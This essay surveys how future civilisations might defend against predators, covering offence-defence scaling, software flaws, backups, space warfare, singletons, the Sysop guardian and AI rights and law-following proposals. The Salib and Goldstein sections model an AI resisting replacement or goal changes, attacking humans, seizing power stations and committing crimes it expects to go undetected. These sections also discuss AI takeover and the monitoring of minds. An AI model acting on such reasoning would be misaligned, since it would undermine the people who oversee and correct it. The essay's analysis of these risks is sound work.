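Abundance would let both attackers and defenders spend far more than they can today. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask which side this would help. They show that the amount an attacker needs to win needn't rise in proportion to the defender's spending, though writers on war often describe the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, $6 million may not beat $2 million. For example, a wall along an entire border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the half.

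They illustrate the point with a simple model of an invasion. Suppose a front has ten sectors, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from each side. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defending soldier it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly, while the attacker packs as many as it can into a few sectors.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders in each sector | Attackers who break through |
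|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

When both sides' armies grow, the attacker benefits at first, because it can concentrate its soldiers where the defence is thin. If the armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers everywhere to stop any attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the Normandy landings of 1944 depended on thin defences. Allied deception made the German army guard many possible landing places, and with much larger armies on both sides it might have defended all of them.

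The pattern occurs if a full defence of any point is enough to stop an attack there, and if the defender has the resources to fully defend every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions but think defence against drone swarms might. Even a civilisation with unlimited wealth would be in danger from a weapon that no local defence could stop.

Strengthening defence only partway may leave everyone worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. The states do worst between these extremes, because they need huge arsenals to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails.

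### Flaws in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and repairs *D*, the expected number left for the attacker to use is

*A* × (100 − *D*) ÷ 100.

If each side finds 10 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

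The defender gets most of the benefit of finding flaws only at the very end of the search. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any one of which is enough to take it over. If each side independently finds 99 of them, there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. A civilisation that can tolerate only one failure in ten million attempts would need either to find practically every flaw or to make sure that no single flaw was fatal.

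AI makes software flaws easier to find, but the effect on security depends partly on whether attackers and defenders find the same ones. They probably will if they use similar AI systems, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this favours the defender, who can repair whatever the attacker would have found. Security also depends on whether defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones, and whether they install repairs before an attacker strikes. In a contest that the American research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, leaving 11 that an attacker with the same tools could have used. Attackers may also be more willing to use an unpredictable AI, since they aren't responsible for keeping services such as hospitals running.

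Superintelligences might be able to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, which would remove many flaws at once. The proof would not stop attackers from exploiting a mistake in the specification, or from bribing or deceiving someone authorized to log in.

### Copies and separate settlements

A civilisation can also reduce the damage from a successful attack. Sandberg thought spreading out was probably the most efficient way to reduce the risk from destructive individuals.

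Suppose the billion minds live in 1,000 separate settlements of a million each, and a successful attack destroys only the settlement where it happens. There are still ten attempts a year. With a defence that stops 99.9% of them, the undivided civilisation lasted about a century on average. With the same defence, the divided one loses an average of one settlement a century, and it can survive indefinitely if it founds new ones at least that quickly. Its members are safer too, since each settlement lasts 100,000 years on average.

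Growth can undo part of this benefit. If every settlement grows to a billion minds, each faces ten attempts a year and lasts only about a century. The civilisation can still survive by founding new settlements, but a typical member is in as much danger as if nobody had spread out.

Separation also fails against anything that spreads from one settlement to the next, such as a computer worm or a replicator that cannot be deterred. The extreme case would be a weapon that destroys everything within reach. Bostrom mentions that a physics experiment might trigger the decay of an unstable vacuum, although analyses suggest the chance is negligible. If someone could do this deliberately, there would be 10,000 attempts a year to destroy every settlement among 1,000 settlements of a billion minds each, and each new settlement would add to the danger.

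Backups protect an individual much as settlements protect a civilisation. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that a government could store copies of a law-enforcing AI in several places so that nobody could easily destroy them all. Suppose a mind keeps five copies of itself, each with a 1% chance per century of being destroyed. If these risks are independent, and the mind replaces lost copies at the end of each century, the chance of losing all five in a given century is one in ten billion.

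More backups make a mind safer from murder but easier to kidnap. A predator may prefer stealing a copy to killing the mind, because it can then search the copy for secrets or threaten to hurt it. If each copy has a 1% chance per century of being stolen, keeping five copies raises the chance of at least one theft to about 5%.

One compromise is to divide a single encrypted copy into five pieces, any three of which are enough to rebuild it. A thief would need to steal three pieces, and a murderer would need to destroy three. At the same 1% risk for each piece, either has about a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding per century, if the owner regularly replaces the pieces with new ones that can't be combined with the old.

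### Attacks across space

Great distances deprive defenders of warning but give them time. In 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers risks to the far future, examined war between galaxies. A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so the target first learns of the attack when the beam arrives. But the attacker can't steer the beam after firing it. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy sees a target in the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, by which time the target has had 5 million years to move.

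A habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second, slower than a walk, would by then be about 1.6 × 10^14 metres from where the attacker expected it, or roughly 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An attacker could still hit a star, because stars move predictably, but habitats and fleets could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

Dodging protects closer neighbours much less. The same change of speed moves a target ten light-minutes away, within the same solar system, only 1.2 kilometres. The largest structures may also be too big to dodge. If they are the most efficient way to use a star's energy, a civilisation that wants to be safe must do without them and use that energy less efficiently, so defence requires a bigger sacrifice than it appears to.

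Conquest is harder than destruction. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invasion ship has to slow down when it arrives. Equipment at home can help to launch it, but it must carry its own fuel for braking. If the ship travels at half the speed of light and its exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

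((1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5))^(1 ÷ 0.2) = 3^5 = 243.

The attackers would have to send 243 tonnes for every tonne that came to rest. A slower ship would need far less fuel but would give the defenders longer to notice it and prepare. Braking against the thin gas between the stars might also save fuel, if the ship could do it without being seen.

A missile doesn't need to brake, and one kilogram at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about three million tonnes of TNT. A predator that wants a star's energy, however, has to arrive in working order or send machines that do. Distance therefore protects a civilisation better from robbery than from annihilation. A missile brings nothing back, so anyone who fires one across interstellar space is probably acting from fear or spite, or to carry out a threat.

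The expansion of the universe will eventually protect distant regions from each other completely. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge, who cautions that he is not a physicist, notes that other galaxies will in time become unreachable even at the speed of light. But this will take many billions of years for the nearer ones, and it will never separate galaxies that gravity holds together, including ours and Andromeda. It also won't separate the stars within a galaxy, so a predator two star systems away will stay within reach.

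### The dispute over expansion

Forethought argues that star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever first settles them could keep them indefinitely. New weapons eventually overcame defenses such as castles and trenches, but that would stop happening once there were no new weapons left to invent. Forethought calls the idea plausible and doesn't claim to establish it from physics. It also estimates that the first settlers would probably need only minutes or hours of the Sun's output to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the reachable galaxies beyond it.

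The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that a catastrophic war between scattered civilisations is likely enough that people should delay settling space for as long as possible. These civilisations would have no common ruler to keep the peace, as in Hobbes's account of life without a state, and long delays in communication would add to the mistrust. A settlement 1,000 light years away might arm itself heavily during the 2,000 years it takes to send a message and get a reply. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this Hobbesian picture is "largely flawed and unpersuasive", and that the greater risk is that people will take it seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

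Much of this disagreement depends on whether a first strike would work. If one civilisation could disarm another without warning, the two would be in the position of Fearon's gunslingers, and Torres's fear would be reasonable. But striking first would gain little if moving habitats and hidden backups would survive to retaliate. Which case holds depends on which weapons turn out to be possible, so neither side can settle the question by citing the distances between stars.

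Deudney, a political scientist, writes mainly about our own solar system, where distance gives little protection. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he warns that the ability to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to steer them towards it. Specialists disagree even about who has the advantage in orbit today. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that advances in military technology, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects favour attackers. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues instead that offence is less dominant than people think, and that this mistaken belief is driving an arms race.

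The most dangerous period may therefore come before anyone has moved far away. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that one group could grow fast enough on Earth to gain a decisive advantage without going into space. If so, there would be no separate settlements to flee to yet. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a self-described quick draft, adds that friendly AIs might expand slowly because the police forces, armies and companies controlling them had no mandate to settle space. An attacker without such limits could claim the resources there first.

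Even if Forethought is right about star systems, a strong border would not protect people from a ruler who preys on them, and it would stop a rescue fleet as effectively as an invading one.

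## Who would enforce the peace

A border keeps out foreign predators, but people also need protection from their neighbours and from whoever guards the border. When Sandberg worried in 2002 about the growing destructive power of individuals, he listed six remedies that people had suggested:

- give up the dangerous technologies
- leave them to an enlightened elite
- leave them to an automatic system that everyone can trust
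- make people nice
- spread out
- monitor everyone in detail, with many parties in control of the monitoring.

Spreading out limits the damage from any one attack, but it doesn't protect people from a predator in their own settlement.

### Giving up dangerous tools, or guarding them

If everyone gave up a dangerous technology, thieves, sadists and fanatics could not use it as a weapon, and nobody could release a runaway replicator by accident. Sandberg thought this unlikely to happen and "not evolutionarily stable", presumably because anyone who kept the technology would have an advantage over those who gave it up.

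Renouncing a weapon would work only if nearly everyone complied. If 1,000 settlements renounce one, and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping its promise for a century, the chance that all of them keep it is about 37%. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that superintelligence might lead to the discovery of a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build. Preventing or containing it could require extreme new forms of surveillance and cooperation, so renouncing such a device would not remove the need for an enforcer.

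Leaving the tools to an elite reduces the number of possible attackers. In the earlier example, a billion minds made ten attempts a year to destroy their civilisation. If only 1,000 typical minds had the necessary tools, there would be one attempt every 100,000 years. But people who want power over others try harder to get such positions. If members of the elite were 1,000 times as dangerous as the average mind, there would be an attempt every century. The elite could also rob everyone else without destroying anything, and its victims would have given up the means to resist.

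### The case for a singleton

A singleton is a single decision-making order at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that under certain conditions only a singleton could stop competition from eliminating everything we value.

Bostrom imagines uploaded minds that can double their numbers in days or less. No economy could grow that fast for long, so most of them would soon have barely enough to survive on. Some would hand over more and more of their thinking, including decisions about their own lives, to specialised modules, until perhaps nothing conscious was left. Others would stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. Both kinds would outcompete what he calls eudaemonic agents, which spend some of their resources on things like friendship, art and play.

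Outcompeting less efficient agents isn't predation if the winners take nothing the losers already own. But Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever against much more powerful rivals, who might steal it openly or influence governments to pass unfair laws. The argument about competition also applies to predators. If minds that rob others multiply faster than minds that don't, someone has to make robbery less successful.

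Ruthless minds could arise even if careful copying stopped random mutations, because minds also change as they grow, learn and add new abilities. Some members of the original population would probably also give up leisure willingly to make more copies of themselves. Rather than try to prevent such minds from arising, Bostrom therefore prefers to change which traits succeed, for example by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising eudaemonic minds.

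A country that did this alone would fall behind. Suppose two countries start with equal resources. One grows by 1% a year, and the other by 0.9% because it spends more on making life worth living. After 3,000 years, the first would have about 95% of their combined resources. A singleton would have no competitors, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run.

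Bostrom's definition of a singleton is much broader than a world government. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. It might hardly interfere in most people's lives. Several powers that signed a treaty to restrain ruthless minds and reliably enforced it would also count. The claim that only a singleton can restrain such minds is therefore close to true by definition. The more useful conclusion is that the arrangement has to cover everyone who could compete, which is a demanding condition.

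Enforcing the peace is especially demanding across interstellar distances. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. Those laws would require colonists to give their descendants the same desire. As technology improved, safety standards would rise so that the probability of defection approached zero. That may not be enough, because if each colony's chance of defecting halves every generation while the number of colonies doubles, the expected number of defections per generation stays the same.

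Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to assume competition won't destroy what we value. He also acknowledges that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, oppressive global regime.

### A guardian built into the environment

Around 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more specific guardian called the Sysop, named after the system operator who runs a computer network. It would be a friendly superintelligence that acted as an operating system for all the matter within its reach. On a well-designed computer, one program can't write to another's memory without permission, even if its author is hostile. Similarly, no one could stab another person without that person's consent, because the Sysop would not let the knife move that way.

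Such a guardian could stop a thief, a sadist and a computer worm equally well, because it wouldn't have to change their goals. It also wouldn't need to punish attackers, since it would prevent every attack.

But the Sysop would need a rule for what counts as an attack. A stabbing clearly does, but the Sysop would also have to decide whether to block a truthful argument that nobody can resist, or an offer of energy on harsh terms from someone who owns the entire supply. People who think their government has answered such questions badly can campaign, emigrate or rebel. Under a Sysop they could do these things only if it let them, so a mistake in its rules might last forever.

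Sandberg objected to automatic guardians by asking why anyone should trust them. A Sysop would be well placed to prey on its subjects, because nobody could punish it, they couldn't leave, and it could watch all of them all the time. If it had goals of its own, the restraint in Thompson's model would protect people only while their work was worth more to it than their resources. An outside predator might also try to corrupt the Sysop, since controlling it would mean controlling everyone.

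Suppose there is a 1% chance that the guardian turns out to be a predator and makes everyone its victim. Each person then has a 1% chance of becoming a victim, the same as in a world without a guardian where predators always catch one person in 100. But in that world the other 99% can still help the victims and improve their defences, whereas a predatory guardian would leave nobody free to do so.

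### Several powers that check one another

Sandberg preferred a society with many centres of power, strong accountability and a network of watchers who also watch each other. He argued that relying on one guardian creates a single point of failure, whereas a network fails only if several unlikely things go wrong together.

Suppose each of five powers has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The benefit of having five depends on how many must agree before anyone uses force.

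| Who must agree | Chance that corrupt powers can use force by themselves | Chance that corrupt powers can block its use |
|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity makes abuse very unlikely, but it lets a single corrupt power protect any predator. Majority rule guards against both abuse and the protection of predators much better than a single guardian does.

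These figures depend on the powers being independent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that even millions of copies of an AI are best described as one decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Five watchers with identical goals and the ability to coordinate would therefore be no safer than one.

Independent powers can also collude, as Poland's neighbours did in 1772 when each took part of its territory. Mutual monitoring might even help them, because each could check that the others took only their agreed share. The powers might instead fight each other. Monitoring should prevent some wars caused by misjudged strength, but not those caused by shifts in power. A committee of powers may also act too slowly against a replicator that doubles every day.

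Sandberg accepted that his network would sometimes fail. He wanted a society that could recover from any likely attack and continue to grow, though "not necessarily unhurt". That is a reasonable aim for attacks that leave enough survivors to rebuild, but it offers no protection against attacks that leave too few.

### The privacy cost of monitoring minds

To prevent an attack, watchers have to find out about it in advance. If weapons require rare materials or large factories, watchers can inspect those without reading people's thoughts. If a mind could design and release a weapon using only its own hardware, watchers might have to read that mind.

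Suppose enforcers scan a billion minds each year, ten of which are planning an attack. The scan detects nearly every plotter and wrongly flags only one innocent mind in a million. It would flag about 1,010 minds, about 1,000 of them innocent. Many of the innocent might be people who imagine violence they would never commit, or who write novels about it.

Anyone who can search minds for murder plots can also search them for passwords, negotiating positions and political opinions. A predator among the watchers could use what it found for blackmail. A sealed program could do the reading and report only whether it had found a plot, but someone would still have to check that nobody had changed what it searched for.

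In the "transparent society" that Sandberg mentions, everyone could also monitor the people who monitor them. This works best among equals, since a human may not understand a superintelligence well enough to monitor it. Bostrom writes that advances in surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form, so mutual monitoring might give way to monitoring by the singleton alone.

Salib and Goldstein think AI systems should not have comprehensive privacy rights. An AI could use its privacy to develop dangerous abilities in secret, and uncertainty about its strength would make war more likely. They suggest that denying an AI privacy might not wrong it if it doesn't value privacy for its own sake. This argument wouldn't apply to most uploaded humans, who would presumably value their privacy as much as they did before uploading.

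### Contracts and property for AI systems

Law can make peace more profitable as well as punish those who break it, but it currently does neither for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein write that in 2026 these systems still have no legal rights or duties of their own. The systems are the property of their creators, and their owners may alter or delete them at will.

Salib and Goldstein consider how humans would interact with AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity, with partly conflicting goals. An AI company would want to replace an AI that shared 40% of its goals with one that shared 80%. The AI would have a reason to resist, and the government would back the company. In their model, each side can either attack or leave the other alone.

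| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it or change its goals.

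A right not to be deleted might help in some cases. People would still exploit the AI's labour, but they would leave it enough to make obedience better than war. For this to work, the AI must get more than 1,000 and the humans must keep more than 3,000, the amount they would get by leaving it alone. Both are possible if the total is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. The AI would also have reason to fear that people would later withdraw a right that was costing them money.

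Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Courts could then enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each deal gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful surprise attack. They don't rely on a contract to keep the peace, because a war might leave no court to enforce it.

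The right to sue matters because contracts are worth little to someone whose property is easy to seize. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition confiscated the assets of its victims, including many merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners couldn't collect debts from a merchant in its prisons, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant.

Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of the model and say that including it would generally just mean that peace required more deals. But for a sufficiently impatient AI, no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth *d* times as much to it as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, the AI prefers peace only if it values a gain a year from now at about 80% or more of the same gain today. With thousands of deals a day,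 it could be extremely impatient and still prefer peace.

Mutual attack is also a stable outcome in their model, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better to trade only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will trade too. If trade is worth 15,000, about 9% confidence is enough. Rights would make peace possible, but each side would still need some reason to expect it from the other.

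The peace also depends on people having something that AI systems want to buy. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people are competing with it for what it needs most, and it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve. They would not give AI systems a right to improve or copy themselves freely, because an AI that suddenly became much stronger might no longer need the peace.

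There is evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to a superintelligence, which could learn to do all of its trading partner's work.

### Would a paperclip maker obey the law?

In a forum post titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Barnett (2024) wrote that an earlier version of the article matched many of his own thoughts on governing AI. The general case for this view doesn't depend on particular payoffs. An AI of about human ability that wants paperclips could steal them, but it might get caught and switched off, and then it couldn't make any more. If it can own a factory, it can get far more paperclips by running one honestly. Only unusual goals, such as a desire to steal for its own sake, would still give it a reason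 to break the law.

One reply is that an AI with a factory could get even more paperclips by also committing a crime that goes undetected. Suppose it could raise the value of its business by secretly releasing a disease, with a 40% chance of getting caught. It might take the risk if the gain was large enough. Property rights make honest work more attractive, but they don't stop an AI from also committing crimes it expects to get away with.

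Another reply is that peace may come on terrible terms. If AI systems could take everything by force, people would be better off making concessions to prevent it. As people became weaker, the AI systems could demand more, and eventually the best terms people could get might be a painless death.

Defenders of AI rights answer that people would also become less of an obstacle as they lost influence, so AI systems would have less reason to harm them, just as few people today have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers. This argument applies to an AI that fears human interference, but not to one that wants the land people live on. Another answer is that today's AI systems might support rules that protect weaker minds because newer systems will one day surpass them too. But the rules would have to cover humans as well as outdated machines, and the machines might see no reason to include humans.

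### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Even a tyrant with no special abilities can prey on millions if enough others obey. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues worry that "AI henchmen" would carry out illegal orders that human officials might refuse. They propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, especially in government, where legal immunity often protects officials from being held to account. An agent would still serve its owner, but only within the law. AI systems can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so programmers wouldn't have to translate each statute into code.

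Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, writes that the central innovation of the law-following AI proposal is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights. Designers would give such an AI a strong motivation to obey the law. If they succeeded, it would obey whether or not it had any property to lose. The proposal is therefore compatible with Salib and Goldstein's argument that an AI with nothing to lose won't fear punishment, since it doesn't rely on fear.

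In an early forum exchange, *Law-Following AI 1*, a defender of law-following AI argued that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it and pursued their own objectives. A critic answered that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. Both points seem right. Obedience to law is most useful as a precaution in case designers fail to give an AI good values or its owner has bad ones.

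The proposal protects people less when the law itself permits predation. A law-following machine would have returned escaped slaves to their owners in any state that required it. A ruler who controlled the legislature could make his orders legal before giving them. The proposal also does nothing about machines built without the restriction, so other machines or people would have to stop those.

### Punishing offenders who can copy or edit themselves

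Punishment deters people partly because they expect to be the ones who suffer it. Suppose a mind makes 100 copies of itself, and one of them steals 1,000 units and gives them to the others. If a court deletes the thief and the group uses 10 units to replace it, the group is still 990 units better off. A copy that cares more about the group than about its own survival will consider the theft worthwhile.

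The court could instead fine the whole group more than 1,000 units, much as courts fine companies for what their employees do. This would give the copies a reason to watch each other, but it would also punish copies that knew nothing about the theft. Deleting all of them would be much harder to justify. A copy made before anyone planned the crime is no more guilty than a burglar's identical twin, while a copy made after the crime remembers committing it and may be as guilty as the original.

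Before its trial, an offender that can edit its own mind could erase its memory of the crime, switch off its fear of prison, or make itself sincerely sorry. A court can't frighten such an offender, but it can still confiscate what the offender stole and the resources it needs for its plans.

The court could also edit the offender, which would stop it from offending again but might not deter others. If the court removes a thief's desire to steal but lets it keep the money, other thieves have little to fear. But a mind that cares mainly about its present goals might dread losing them more than being deleted, because the edited mind could work against those goals. The power to edit minds would be very dangerous if a government wanted to use it on its critics.

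Digital prisons might also make cruelty very easy. A court that ran a prisoner's mind at 10,000 times normal speed could impose a 1,000-year sentence in about five weeks. By Becker's reasoning, such sentences could deter crime even if offenders were rarely caught. But they would be monstrous for anyone wrongly convicted, and the job of warden would attract sadists.

### Making minds kinder

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that people urgently need moral enhancement. Doing great harm is easier than doing great good, and technology is making it easier still. But our sympathies evolved in small groups and extend poorly to strangers and future generations. Persson and Savulescu therefore support research into drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and just, alongside ordinary moral education.

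Moral enhancement would remove malice and indifference if it worked on everyone, and nobody would need to read minds or build prisons. But people who enjoy cruelty have the least reason to volunteer. By the earlier calculation, halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk from a devastating weapon only slightly. People who became kinder could also be easier to exploit if they became more trusting.

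The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement could take away our freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has no merit. In reply, Savulescu and Persson imagine a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to decide to commit a grave crime such as murder. People who would never make that decision lose nothing. Harris's objection seems weak for murder, since the victim's freedom matters too. But the God Machine is in effect a Sysop inside people's heads, so we would have the same reasons to distrust it.

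Sandberg doubted whether minds should be redesigned, asking whether society exists for the individual or the individual for society. He also thought redesign might not work on some kinds of mind. The designers would also be people not yet improved themselves, and a ruler might well regard obedience as the most important virtue.

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that uploads who plan to change their own minds could first appoint a copy of themselves as overseer, with the power to reverse the change if the copy thought it was for the worse. This is a sensible precaution for a decent person who is afraid of becoming ruthless. But if a sadist agreed to become kind, the copy overseeing the change would still be a sadist and might well reverse it.

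### Matching the defence to the predator

No remedy on Sandberg's list works well against every kind of predator without creating a new danger.

| Predator | Defences that suit it | Defences that fail |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that weighs gains and losses | Profitable trade, enforceable contracts, fines on whole groups of copies, rivals able to retaliate | Threats from anyone too weak to carry them out |
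| A malicious agent that will accept any penalty | Keeping weapons out of its reach, monitoring, physical barriers, changing its motives | Trade and punishment |
| A replicator without a mind | Checks on copying, control of supplies, quarantine, automatic destruction | Law, trade, punishment and moral persuasion |

Only some malicious agents belong in the second row. A sadist who hopes to live for a million years has a lot to lose, and might settle for simulated victims that feel nothing. The hardest agents to stop are fanatics willing to die for their cause and extortionists who have bound themselves to carry out their threats.

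The threat of replicators is the strongest argument for an automatic guardian, because stopping them wouldn't require reading anyone's mind or judging whether a bargain was fair. A system that only destroyed unauthorised replicators would be less dangerous than a Sysop that governed everything. It would still need enough force to stop a swarm, so several independent powers should have to agree before anyone could change what it was allowed to destroy.

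A superintelligence stronger than all its neighbours combined might be impossible to deter, even if it weighed gains and losses perfectly, because nobody could impose the losses. Its neighbours would have to rely on its motives, or on restrictions they had imposed while they were still strong enough.
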